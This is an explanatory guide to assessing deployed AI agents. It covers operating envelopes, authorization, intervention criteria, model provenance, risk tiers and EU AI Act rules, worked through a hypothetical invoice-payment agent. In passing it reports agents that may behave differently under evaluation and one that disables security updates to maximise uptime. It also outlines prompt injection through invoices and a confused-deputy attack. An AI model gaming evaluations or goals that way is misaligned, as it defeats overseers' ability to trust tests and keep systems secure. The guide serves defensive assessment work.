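# Assessing a deployed AI agent: expected behaviour, authorization, intervention and model history

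## What an assessment of a deployed agent has to establish

An AI agent is a system in which a model, today usually a large language model, chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using tools, with limited human direction. Companies use agents to write code, sort support tickets, screen job applicants and process invoices. An agent that gets a fact wrong may have changed a customer record or sent money by the time anyone notices, whereas a chatbot would only have given a wrong answer. The deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work and controls its setting, therefore needs a deployment-specific assessment, which is a documented judgement about that agent with the tools, permissions, users and safeguards it actually has in that setting.

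A hypothetical wholesaler pays about 3,000 supplier invoices a month. Its accounts-payable agent reads each invoice, looks up the purchase order and the delivery note, and prepares the payment. The agent releases payments of up to €5,000 on its own and holds larger ones for the payments supervisor.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text, and sometimes images, and produces text. It needs ordinary software, running in a loop around it, to open a ledger or move money.

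When an invoice arrives, the software assembles the model's input: standing instructions, the task, any notes from memory, and a description of each available tool. The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call, a short structured request to do something such as fetch purchase order 4471. The software checks whether the agent has permission to make that call, runs it, and adds the result to the input. The model then produces its next request, and in this way the agent fetches the order and the delivery note, compares the amounts, and prepares the payment. The cycle ends when the model returns a final answer, when it hits a limit on steps or spending, or when the next step has to wait for a person's approval.

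Some of the text that enters the loop comes from outside parties. A supplier writes an invoice, for example, and the model reads it in the same stream of text as the deployer's instructions. Someone who hides a command in an invoice, hoping the model will follow it, is attempting a prompt injection. Memory also lets earlier information influence later actions, so a wrong note about a supplier saved in March can affect a payment in June.

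The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), divides an agent into eight parts: the model, its instructions, memory, planning, tools, the protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another, controls, and logging. IMDA added controls and logging to the core components in its May 2026 update, so these safeguards now count as part of the agent. The framework also distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of things it can do, from its autonomy, its freedom to decide how to do them. Tools and permissions determine the action-space, instructions and the degree of human involvement determine the autonomy, and the model developer controls very little of either.

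### Why a test of the model cannot settle the matter

Suppose the developer reports that its model copies a supplier's account number correctly 99.8 per cent of the time (again an invented figure). At 3,000 invoices a month, that makes about six wrong numbers. In a firm where the agent only drafts payments, a clerk has a chance to catch these errors, but where the agent also releases payments, they go out with the wrong account numbers. The two firms use the same model with the same score, and differ only in a permission the developer never saw.

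The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, makes the same point more generally, that one agent carries very different risks depending on whether it can send external messages, modify records, export data or trigger financial actions. The Forum argues that standard model benchmarks often miss tool misuse, failures that spread through connected systems, and unplanned interactions among several agents. It adds that many real failures come from integration, workflow design or loosely defined authority. It gives no incident counts for this last claim, so the claim is best read as the experience of the practitioners it consulted.

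Two of IMDA's case studies illustrate this. Stability Solutions, a blockchain infrastructure company in the US and Singapore, runs 26 internal agents with wide access to company information. When it built its first agent for outsiders, to answer questions about the company, it judged the risk higher because untrusted people could now attack the agent. It gave the new agent a separate, curated memory and had employees vet outside messages before they reached it. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, wanted to know whether an employee with access to property data could get an internal agent to reveal hotel revenue figures. The consultancy Knovel tested this with seven user accounts across four domains of data. No model developer could have run that test, because the correct result depended on the company's own rules about which employees may see which data.

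The developer's tests still matter because a weakness in a model is present wherever the model is used. The Forum warns that many agents in one organisation may share a model, so a single flaw can affect all of them at once. A deployer who tests only the workflow may miss it. The deployer's own tests may also be unreliable. Six cyber security agencies from five countries caution in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. An assessor therefore needs evidence about both the model and the setting.

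### The four questions

At the least, an assessor needs answers to these:

1. What should the agent do? The answer is an operating envelope, a written and testable statement of what the agent may do, must not do, and may do only with approval.
2. Who authorized this action? The answer leads from the action back to a principal, the person on whose authority the agent acted, through every grant of authority in between.
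3. When must someone step in? The answer is a set of intervention criteria, conditions fixed in advance that require approval, a pause, a rollback or a shutdown.
4. What did others do to the model before it arrived? The answer is the model's provenance: the documented origin and change history of the model and its data, including any fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model to change its behaviour.

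For example, the wholesaler's agent releases €4,800 to a long-standing supplier at 2:10 a.m. The invoice matches the order, but the supplier's bank details changed the previous afternoon.

If the wholesaler has no operating envelope, nobody can say whether this payment was a mistake, because it was under the limit and it matched. It is a breach only if it broke a written rule, such as a ban on paying into a new account until someone has phoned the supplier. Agents are also prone to meeting a goal as stated while defeating its purpose, and measuring only the stated goal won't reveal this. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they cause reboots.

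Now suppose the rule exists, but nobody can find out who authorized the change of bank details. Only the agent's name appears in the log for the edit and the payment. The six agencies describe a similar case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once, at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the workflow, inherits the agent's access, modifies contracts and approves payments. Because every action runs under a trusted identity, the audit log looks legitimate and the organisation detects the attack late. The scenario is hypothetical, but security engineers have long known the pattern as the "confused deputy", in which someone with little authority gets a trusted program to misuse its own authority.

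Missing intervention criteria are harder to notice because the firm does have monitoring. A monitor may have flagged the new bank details at four in the afternoon, but if no criterion requires anyone to hold payments to that supplier, the alert waits in a queue and the money goes out ten hours later. IMDA points out that agents act too fast for many oversight mechanisms to stop an unauthorized action before it does harm, and that errors compound. In its example, an agent makes up an inventory figure, which leads to orders for far too much or far too little stock.

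The model's history is the easiest of the four to leave out, because the wholesaler can see the other three for itself. Suppose the agent passed every test in March, and in May the company that built it switched to a version of the model with further training on payment records from customers who valued speed. The envelope, permissions and alerts would be unchanged, but the March results would no longer describe the model in use. Malicious changes can enter the same way. The six agencies list corrupted training data and supply-chain tampering among the ways to turn an agent against its owner. An assessor can use the model's history to decide what to test and to recognize when old results no longer apply, though rarely to predict what the model will do.

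The answers also depend on one another. An authorization means little unless it refers to a defined set of actions, and a criterion for intervening requires a defined limit on the agent's behaviour. IMDA reports that Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, covers most of these points with a single digital credential. The director of human resources issues it before each monthly run of the company's payroll agent, specifying which employee records the agent may use, which expense rules apply and how large the bank transfer may be. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks any that fall outside it and logs the attempt. The credential sets what the agent may do, on whose authority, and when the system stops it. IMDA's account does not describe the agent's underlying model, where it came from or who has trained it since.

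These four questions are a judgement about the minimum, and one can argue for more. IMDA, for example, devotes a quarter of its framework to the people who use agents, including the danger that they forget how to do the work themselves. But many other items help answer one of the four questions. Logs make it possible to trace an authorization, and deployment-layer controls (safeguards outside the model), such as a sandbox or a spending limit, enforce the envelope. How deep to go into each question depends on the risks of the deployment and the duties of its sector. A named person has to accept the residual risk, which is the danger left once the controls are in place.

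### Who can know what

At least five parties each hold some of the answers. The model developer trains the model and knows the most about its data, its fine-tuning and the weaknesses found in tests, but probably knows nothing about the wholesaler. The agent builder connects the model to instructions, tools and memory, and may fine-tune it again. It understands the product's design but learns a customer's approval rules only if the customer explains them. The deployer knows its suppliers, staff and spending limits, but it knows only what vendors choose or have agreed to disclose about what was done to the model before delivery and who did it. Users, such as the wholesaler's clerks, see individual requests and results, and are often the first to notice something odd. The affected third party, here the supplier still waiting for €4,800, sees only the outcome and may not know that an agent was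 involved.

Real arrangements are more complicated. IMDA's version of the chain has separate places for platform and tool providers, and IMDA notes that a firm that builds its own agent is both builder and deployer. The chain ends with the end user, so it leaves out the unpaid supplier. The World Economic Forum comes closer to covering the supplier. It asks deployers to register the agent's consequential actions, including those that affect people outside the organisation, and to assign a checkpoint to each.

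Developers and deployers need information from each other. In the Forum's scheme, developers document the agent's capabilities, known limitations, training methods and data sources, while the deployer defines the agent's role, the limits of its authority and the actions that need a checkpoint. The Forum argues that developers cannot choose or configure the right system without the deployer's definition. IMDA warns that it can be hard to learn what information a third party's agent relies on or how it stores data, and advises deployers to demand disclosures, narrowly scoped access keys and logs of tool calls. If a vendor will not supply these, IMDA advises deployers to find another vendor, build in-house or narrow the agent's job, for instance by keeping sensitive data away from it.

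*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concludes that responsibility for agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, and that no single actor can ensure that an agent is reliable, secure and trustworthy. Only the deployer can bring the answers together, however, because it alone decides whether the agent runs.

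### Coverage in four documents of 2026

These four publications are among the fullest recent guidance on the subject, but none is binding. IMDA calls its framework (version 1.5, last updated on 5 June 2026) a "living document" of current best practices. The six agencies say their guidance is general and is not legal advice, and they describe the relevant standards as immature. The Singapore Consensus is a scientific agreement on research priorities. Its companion report on agentic risk management sets out ten principles, and Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that the practices and evidence behind them vary considerably in maturity. The Forum calls its authorization record, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, an "early contribution" to standardization, and its playbook carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the Forum's views.

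The table gives the main provisions on each question. For the companion report it names the principles that bear on the question.

| Question | IMDA | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Casper and Mindermann, companion report | World Economic Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What should it do? | Substantial: limits on tools, set procedures, tests of policy compliance | Partial: constrained objectives and "do-not-do" rules | Indirect: validated deployment | Full: role, scope, and lists of permitted, conditional and prohibited actions |
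| Who authorized this action? | Substantial: unique agent identity with a link to a person, department or supervising agent; recorded delegations | Substantial: verified identities, recorded grant chains with expiry | Direct: traceable identity, least privilege, auditability | Substantial: named owners, an approver for each consequential action |
| When must someone step in? | Substantial: approval checkpoints, a set response for each type of alert | Substantial: human approval points, automatic cuts to permissions | Direct: interruptibility, runtime assurance, human oversight | Substantial: escalation triggers; tests of pause, revocation and shutdown |
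| What did others do to the model? | Thin: vendor disclosures on capabilities and data handling, review after model updates | Partial: inventories of software components, vetted suppliers | No principle of its own; supply chains remain a research topic | Partial: developers document training methods and data sources |

The bottom row is the weakest. A software bill of materials, which the six agencies recommend, lists the components in a product. It can show that an agent contains a certain library, but a deployer could read all of it without learning that someone had fine-tuned the model on another firm's payment records. The Forum goes furthest by asking developers to document training methods and data sources, but its completion tests for approving an agent include no step in which the deployer checks that documentation.

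The documents give conflicting advice on the wholesaler's case. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and releasing payments hardly fits that description. IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible actions, including payments, yet it also presents Terminal 3's payroll agent as an example of good controls. A deployer who follows the stricter advice would let the agent draft payments and have a person release each one.

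No standards body or regulator seems to have adopted a fixed minimum list for assessing a single deployed agent. The Forum designed its profile to work within ISO 42001 and the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, both of which deal with how an organisation manages AI as a whole. There is demand for something more specific. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a consultation about AI agent security by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Respondents widely agreed that established security practice needs adapting for agents, and they wanted the government to provide implementation guidance and promote standards, among other things. Until such a standard exists, a deployer can use the four questions, which are a synthesis, to find gaps, but no one can certify an agent against them.

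## Describe the deployment and decide how much assessment it needs

Each of the four questions is about "the agent", so the deployer first has to write down exactly what that agent consists of. The assessor can use the same description to estimate how much could go wrong, and therefore how much assessment is worth doing. The job may also turn out not to need an agent.

### When a script is the better choice

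A scripted workflow follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance. It handles the same input the same way every time, and a tester can check each branch. In an agent, the model chooses the steps. That helps when inputs vary too much to list every case beforehand, but it makes the outcome harder to predict. IMDA notes that deterministic workflows, such as scripts, suit some jobs better than agents do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that organisations with repetitive work consider the full range of solutions, including dropping low-value processes.

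A script is usually the better choice if the inputs arrive in a fixed format, the rule is exact, and the exceptions are few enough to send to a person. If the layout is unfamiliar, a script often stops with an error, while a model tends to continue and produce something plausible. Stopping is better when a payment is involved. Scripts can also fail silently, for instance when a supplier swaps two columns, but a programmer can find the faulty line and correct it for every later invoice.

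According to IMDA, most companies' agents are hybrids that combine fixed rules with some autonomy. The wholesaler at first gave the agent all 3,000 of its monthly invoices. About 1,000 come from large suppliers as structured electronic files, with the order number, amount and bank account in fixed fields. A script can compare these fields with the order and the delivery note, so the wholesaler moves these invoices from the agent to a script.

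The other 2,000 invoices arrive by email as PDFs, scans or plain text, and many involve part-deliveries, credit notes or missing order numbers. The agent continues to handle these, which average €1,800 each and total €3.6 million a month (all these figures are invented). Many of them could still be handled by a hybrid system, where the model reads the invoice and a script decides whether to pay. But the wholesaler also wants the agent to resolve mismatches, and accepts more risk for that.

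### The inventory

An inventory covers the model and its version, the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the model's input), the tools, data sources, memory and credentials, any sub-agents the agent can call or create, its users, the people it affects, and its owner. Much of this also appears in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, which the Digital Transformation Agency announced on 4 June 2026. The wholesaler's entries, again invented, look like this:

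| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task and owner | Match emailed supplier invoices and pay them; the finance director owns the agent |
| Model and version | A vendor's fine-tuned version of an open-weight model, vendor release 2.3 |
| System prompt | Version 7 |
| Tools | Read the invoice mailbox; look up orders and delivery notes; read and edit supplier records, including bank details; prepare payments; release payments of up to €5,000 |
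| Data sources | Emails and attachments from outside; orders, delivery notes and supplier records from inside |
| Memory | Notes on suppliers, kept from one invoice to the next with no expiry date |
| Credentials | One account in the agent's name for the mailbox, the ledger and the bank connection |
| Sub-agents | None, and the agent cannot create any |
| Users | Accounts-payable clerks and the payments supervisor |
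| Affected people | Suppliers, some of them sole traders, and their staff |
| Controls | The payment software enforces the €5,000 limit and holds larger payments for the supervisor; it logs every tool call |

The model entry needs to name both the original open-weight model and the vendor's release, because a change to either could change how the agent behaves. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set by training, so that anyone can run it or train it further, as the vendor did. An entry such as "latest version" doesn't identify the model in use, because the vendor can replace the model without anyone at the wholesaler having to edit the inventory.

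The entry for each tool should state what the agent can do with it, because "ledger access" could mean reading balances or changing them. In the wholesaler's tools row, an assessor should look closely at the supplier records. An agent that can both edit bank details and release payments can send money to the wrong account without anyone else's involvement, and many firms deliberately give those two jobs to different people.

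Prompts and memory are easy to overlook because staff can change them without touching any code. The Digital Transformation Agency advises agencies to log, approve and version their prompts, and to be able to roll them back. It also recommends defining what an agent may store in memory, for how long, and how to purge it. The wholesaler has not yet set a time limit for its agent's memory.

The entries together describe one configuration, and every finding should include its number. Suppose a tester sends the agent 50 fake invoices with new bank details, and it holds all 50. The vendor then adds a tool for emailing suppliers. The prompt still tells the agent to confirm new bank details with the supplier, so it emails the address on the fake invoice, and the fraudster confirms them. The test result was correct for the earlier configuration, but the wholesaler no longer uses that configuration.

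For this reason, IMDA added advice on change management to its 2026 update, warning that small changes can have large effects, especially in complex systems. In one of its case studies, PwC Singapore uses three linked agents to draft internal reports. The team that built the agents watches for changes to the model and puts updates through the firm's normal change process, so users don't have to spot model changes themselves.

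The configuration never stays completely fixed, because the agent's memory grows with every invoice it processes. An assessor can save a copy of the memory on the day of the test, along with the rules for what the agent may add to it. A test with an empty memory is weak evidence of how an agent behaves after six months of collecting notes.

### How deep the assessment should go

IMDA lists factors that raise an agent's risk, some by making a failure worse and others by making it more likely. External access does both, since an agent can leak data to an outside system and an outsider can attack the agent through the same connection. The table applies these factors to the wholesaler. The ratings are judgements, because IMDA gives no scores or weights.

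| Factor | What raises the risk | The wholesaler's agent | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error | Mistakes are costly, or many processes depend on the agent | It pays real money into real accounts | High |
| Data sensitivity | Personal or confidential data, especially with lasting memory | Bank details and prices, with notes kept between invoices | High |
| External access | Untrusted inputs, or actions on outside systems | Anyone can email it an invoice, and it instructs the bank | High |
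| Scope of actions | Writing as well as reading; a wide choice of tools | Few tools, but it can change records and move money | Medium |
| Reversibility | Actions that create obligations or are hard to undo | The bank may fail to recover a payment to a fraudster | High |
| Autonomy | The agent plans its own workflow | A set procedure, but no approval up to €5,000 | Medium |
| Task complexity | Many steps that need judgement | Matching three documents, with frequent exceptions | Medium |
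| Outside provider | The deployer has little view of how the agent works | The vendor fine-tuned the model and updates it | High |
| System complexity | Several agents, or feedback loops | One agent | Low |

It is safer to set the tier by the most damaging action the agent can take, however rarely it takes it, and to use the likelihood factors to move borderline cases up or down. Averaging these ratings would be a mistake, because a stolen payment is just as hard to recover when the system is simple.

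Dayos, an automation company in Singapore and the US, sorted the tickets for its internal IT agent into three tiers. It scored each type of ticket by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves about 60 per cent of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the last 10 per cent, which include security changes and new permissions.

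The pharmaceutical company MSD instead grades whole agents on five levels of agency. Agents at the lowest levels get a light review, those in the middle get the company's established AI impact assessment, and those at the highest go to its enterprise architects, with testing where appropriate. MSD's method is useful for sorting many agents, while Dayos's works better for a single agent with a mix of harmless and dangerous duties. IMDA reports no error rates for either company. The cases are evidence that tiers are workable, but not that they prevent harm.

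For a single deployment, three tiers are probably enough. All of them answer the four questions, but with different amounts of evidence:

- **Low:** the vendor's documents and a short test of ordinary cases.
- **Medium:** the deployer's own tests, including attempts at misuse, and a sample of actions traced back to the people who authorized them.
- **High:** all of this, plus attacks by testers from outside the project, the vendor's evidence about its fine-tuning, a rehearsed shutdown, and approval by someone who neither built nor bought the agent.

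The wholesaler's agent belongs in the high tier. It handles 2,000 invoices a month averaging €1,800, or €3.6 million in total, so fewer than 720 can be above €5,000. The agent therefore makes more than 1,280 payments a month without human approval. The €5,000 limit caps the loss on each of these payments but not the total, so a mistake repeated across 100 invoices could cost up to €500,000.

Limiting agents to low-risk tasks, as the six agencies do, would rule out this agent. They have good reasons for the limit, since an assessment may miss a fault, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that security tools for agents have gaps. But a blanket rule would apply regardless of controls such as a payment limit, and it would exclude many of the jobs companies want agents to do.

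Dayos's scheme suggests a compromise in which the agencies' rule applies to each action instead of to the whole agent. Removing the agent's permission to edit bank details would add little work for the wholesaler, because such changes are rare and a clerk can make them. Having a clerk release every payment would add more, about 67 hours a month for 2,000 payments at two minutes each (an invented figure). If the wholesaler did both, the agent would only draft payments and would drop to the medium tier. Removing a permission often takes less work than gathering enough evidence to justify keeping it. For now the agent keeps both permissions, so it needs the full assessment.

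### High-risk agents under the EU AI Act

The law may require more assessment than the deployer's own tier does. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models are enough to cover them. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. The Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May, explain the two ways a system can qualify as high-risk.

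An agent can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. The first applies if the agent is a product covered by certain EU product safety legislation, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. The second applies if the agent's use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the listed uses within these areas count, so a school's agent for ordering paper towels is not high-risk just because it works in education.

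The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, sets the intended purpose through its instructions, sales material and technical documents. It can't avoid the high-risk class with one line in its terms of service. If it presents an agent as suitable for almost any use and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk ones, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. A deployer that repurposes an ordinary agent for a high-risk use may take on the provider's legal duties.

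Adding a human reviewer isn't enough on its own to take an agent out of the high-risk class. Under the European Commission's draft, a provider can claim an exemption for a system that does narrow procedural or preparatory work, or that only improves something a person has already finished. Human involvement can help to prove that a system does this kind of work, but a system that profiles people can't be exempt. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid the high-risk class either, because the Commission would treat them as a single system. This would apply, for example, if one agent collects a loan applicant's payslips, another calculates what she can afford and a third recommends a decision.

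These duties, which include logging and human oversight, do not apply until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027 respectively. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026).

According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready, so companies shouldn't plan for another delay. A high-risk system that is on the market or in service before its date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor's redesign in 2029 could therefore bring a previously exempt agent under the Act, which is another reason to keep the version history. The exemption is not open-ended for systems intended for public authorities, for which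 the European Commission gives a deadline of August 2030.

Paying suppliers is not an Annex III use, so the wholesaler's agent is not high-risk under the Act. It is still in the high tier of the wholesaler's own scheme because much of the risk is to the wholesaler's money, whereas the Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

The legal answer could change if the wholesaler gave the agent new work. If the agent began deciding which customers could buy on credit, the wholesaler would have to check the list again. The European Commission counts sole traders as natural persons, though it would exclude a score based purely on business data. If the agent began emailing suppliers, the Act's transparency rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026, could become relevant. The wholesaler would count as the deployer even if the vendor ran the software. According to Jones Walker's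 *Label Me This* (2026), the Commission's November 2026 guidelines on those rules set out that it considers who takes responsibility for deciding to deploy a system and for how it is used, and does not necessarily require technical control.

Other laws also apply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists those for providers, including laws on data protection, cyber security and product liability. Data protection law matters most to the wholesaler because its supplier records include sole traders and named contacts.

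### Finance, health care, infrastructure and government

An agent that evaluates a consumer's creditworthiness is high-risk under Annex III, even if a bank employee makes the final decision. This classification does not cover agents that only assess companies or whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud.

Bank of Singapore, the private banking arm of OCBC, uses agents that read clients' tax filings, property documents and dividend statements, then draft a memo on the source of the clients' wealth. The agents start only when a set workflow triggers them, and people check the income documents and approve the memo. The European Commission's draft would leave such a system outside the credit category if an EU bank used it only against money laundering, but the system could become high-risk if the bank also intended it to help evaluate clients' creditworthiness. An assessor at a bank therefore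 has to find out how the bank uses an agent's output.

Product law can make a health care agent high-risk. An agent that reads a patient's test results and proposes a dose would normally count as a medical device, and if that device needs an outside conformity assessment, the high-risk duties apply from August 2028. An agent that only books appointments would normally not be a medical device, but IMDA points out that a wrong appointment can affect a patient's health, so a hospital should set its own tier by what happens to patients when the agent fails. In health insurance, the European Commission counts assessing a person's risk or setting the premium as high-risk, but not checking whether a claim is valid.

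The draft classes an agent used in critical infrastructure as high-risk only if it directly protects people or property from physical harm and its user is an operator that a member state has formally identified as critical. An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network qualifies, but a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline does not if separate safety systems keep working without it. The European Commission also excludes systems that only optimise traffic flow, though it accepts that they may affect the availability of services. An operator could therefore cause a serious disruption with an agent that the law does not class as high-risk. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are stricter, and advise against ever giving an agent broad access to critical systems.

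Government agencies answer to the public for decisions that people often can't get from anyone else. Suppose an Australian agency wants an agent to prepare benefit claims. The Digital Transformation Agency's addendum applies on top of the government's existing AI technical standard. The Digital Transformation Agency calls the addendum best-practice guidance, but many of its criteria begin with "must". Under the addendum, the agency deploying the agent must confirm that its data are good enough and secure enough for the agent's level of autonomy before it moves past early design or experiments. It must also make a person accountable for the agent's decisions, give the agent its own identity and credentials, and monitor whether the agent stays within its permitted scope.

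An inventory depends on several items that agencies "should" have but are not required to, including the list of tools, the rules for memory, the versioned prompts, and a central view of which agents are running. An agency could therefore meet every "must" even if its accountable official has never seen a full list of what the agent can do.

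## Define expected operating behaviour

The inventory shows that the wholesaler's agent can pay any supplier in the ledger, into any account, up to €5,000 at a time and with no limit on how often. The wholesaler has written down the agent's purpose, "pay emailed supplier invoices correctly and on time", but not yet which payments would be wrong. No tester could fail an agent against that purpose, because the clerks, the supervisor and the finance director may each mean something different by "correctly". The operating envelope has to define which payments are wrong before the agent starts work.

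### From a purpose to an envelope

Software engineers have long had to turn broad aims into conditions that someone can check. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes Hagar and Diakopoulos's version for agents, which is to identify the commitments that matter for the work, turn them into operating instructions, and keep those instructions in configuration files that people can inspect. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) list what such a document should contain. They drew up the list with two senior practitioners and have not yet tried it on real systems, so it is best used as a checklist.

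The wholesaler starts by defining success for each invoice. The agent succeeds if it pays the right amount once, into the supplier's confirmed account, by the due date, or if it hands a doubtful invoice to a clerk and gives the reason. If only payments counted as success, an agent trying to meet the due date would do better by paying doubtful invoices.

The definition also needs stop conditions, such as a deadline or a maximum number of attempts. Arora and colleagues say that someone should deliberately decide whether an agent keeps trying, and they call the lack of such a decision a common source of runaway behaviour. In one of IMDA's case studies, the Singapore company Cyber Sierra runs an agent that fills in security questionnaires. The system ends the run if the agent's answer still fails the checks after three rounds of revision.

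Next, the wholesaler goes through the tool inventory and sorts the actions into three groups. The agent may read the mailbox, look up orders and release payments of up to €5,000 on its own. It may prepare larger payments, but the supervisor must approve them. It may never create a supplier or change its own limits, even if told to. One tool can fall into two groups, as the payment tool does here, so the wholesaler has to sort by action and amount as well as by tool. Arora and colleagues add that some tools are harmless on their own but dangerous when combined, and that the document should forbid such combinations or require a check between them. Editing bank details and then releasing a payment is one such combination.

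The permitted actions then need limits. The wholesaler sets a daily limit as well as the limit per payment, and lets the agent pay only existing suppliers. Notes in the agent's memory expire after 90 days, and its authority to pay lapses after six months unless the finance director renews it (these figures are invented, like the rest of the case). Approvals can also be limited in time. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's cases, needs new approval to edit files in each session, but approval for a particular shell command can last for the whole project.

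Some properties must hold in every run, however unusual the invoice. For example, each invoice must lead to at most one payment. Such rules depend on exact terms. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Luong Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent screening new customers missed two matches on a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule had stripped the accents from Vietnamese names. The wholesaler could make a similar mistake with a rule about "the same supplier", because one firm's name may be spelled several ways. Its rules therefore identify suppliers by bank account number when counting payments.

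Finally, the envelope has to cover the awkward cases:

- **Conflicting instructions.** The envelope takes precedence over any request, and the supervisor's requests over a clerk's. Invoices, emails and memory notes are information and carry no authority at all. A supervisor who wants an exception has to get the envelope changed.
- **Conflicting or missing data.** The order and the supplier record outrank the invoice, and the invoice outranks a memory note. Cyber Sierra's agent gave wrong answers when it found several versions of a document, some of them expired, so the team reorganised the sources to give it only current ones. If the agent cannot find a fact it needs, it asks a clerk instead of guessing.
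- **A failing tool.** A timeout from the bank does not mean that the payment failed. The agent has to find out what happened before it tries again, or it may pay twice.

### A formal definition

Luong Tuan and Sanyal give the envelope a mathematical form. For an agent A, they define it as a tuple, which is an ordered list of parts:

E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

Their worked example is an agent that helps a financial firm to comply with US rules on money laundering.

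| Symbol | Meaning | The compliance agent's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Π (pi), permission boundary | The actions the agent may perform | Flag suspicious activity, file two kinds of report to the authorities, escalate; it may not approve loans or execute trades |
| Σ (sigma), domain scope | The subject areas in which the agent may reason | Money laundering, customer identification, sanctions |
| Φ (phi), safety properties | Conditions that must hold in every run | Never tell a customer about a report of suspicious activity; always verify identity before opening an account's data |
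| Γ (gamma), governance constraints | Regulatory rules that bound the agent's decisions | US regulations and supervisors' guidance |
| Λ (lambda), autonomy level | How far the agent may act independently, from L0 to L3 | L2 |

At L0 the agent only suggests, and a person approves every action. At L1 it proposes a plan for approval. At L2 it acts within its bounds and escalates when its confidence falls below a threshold. At L3 it acts alone within its bounds and reports afterwards.

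A run of the agent produces a trace, a record of alternating states and actions. A state s is the situation at one step, and an action a is what the agent does there. The run complies with the envelope if four conditions hold at every step i:

- aᵢ ∈ Π: the action is on the permitted list.
- domain(sᵢ) ⊆ Σ: the subject matter lies within the agent's scope.
- φ(sᵢ) is true for every safety property φ in Φ.
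- γ(sᵢ, aᵢ) is true for every governance constraint γ in Γ.

A computer can check these conditions if each φ and γ is precise enough. However, none of the four conditions includes the autonomy level Λ. If "release payment" is in Π, a payment of €7,000 without approval passes unless Γ contains a separate constraint on it. A single level for the whole agent is also a poor fit for a wholesaler that wants L3 behaviour for small payments and L0 for large ones. Arora and colleagues sort each action separately, which handles this more easily.

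The other difficulty is that every condition looks at a single step. Even the compliance agent's own rule, to verify identity before opening an account's data, concerns two steps in a certain order. The check works only if the state contains a note that the verification took place. Luong Tuan and Sanyal therefore propose an extension in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. One of their rules reads:

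□(amount > 10,000 ⇒ ◇ file_ctr)

The box means "always" and the diamond means "eventually", so whenever a transaction exceeds $10,000, the agent must eventually file a currency transaction report. Because "eventually" has no deadline, a monitor watching a live agent can never detect a violation, since the report might still come. A deployer should specify the actual deadline, such as "within 24 hours".

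The paper proposes deriving most of the envelope automatically from an ontology, a formal description of the concepts and rules in a field. It warns that a regulation missing from the ontology creates a blind spot. A wholesaler with one agent could more easily write the envelope by hand.

Their experiment tested how well a model generates test scenarios, not whether an envelope makes an agent safer. With the ontology, the model's scenarios covered 48.3 per cent of a checklist of 125 regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1 per cent when it worked from invented user types. The advantage over a plain prompt was not statistically significant, and the ontology did not help find planted faults. The same author designed the checklist and the ontology, so the checklist is not a fully independent measure. The paper discloses that he also founded the company that develops the platform. The tuple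 is a useful way to organise an envelope, but there is no evidence yet that it improves safety.

### Envelopes and contracts

*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) describes a similar document from a business perspective, called the Agent Operating Envelope. It lists permitted and prohibited actions and the approvals required, within a stated scope of accounts, data, tools and counterparties. It also sets operating limits, the duration of the mandate, a resource ceiling, and the conditions for escalating a case or revoking the agent's authority. A payments agent needs amounts, counterparties and duration to be specified, and the tuple has no separate fields for them.

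Their fictional example is a bank's assistant that explains bills and pays them once the client approves. Each approval covers one payee, account, amount, currency and date, and the client must approve again if any of these changes. The wholesaler can copy this rule for its large payments. Without it, a supervisor could approve €8,000 for one account and the agent could send it to another. Cuneo and colleagues also say that whoever authorises the envelope must consider simultaneous actions, their order and the total exposure. However, they provide no notation for such rules and have not tested their framework in practice.

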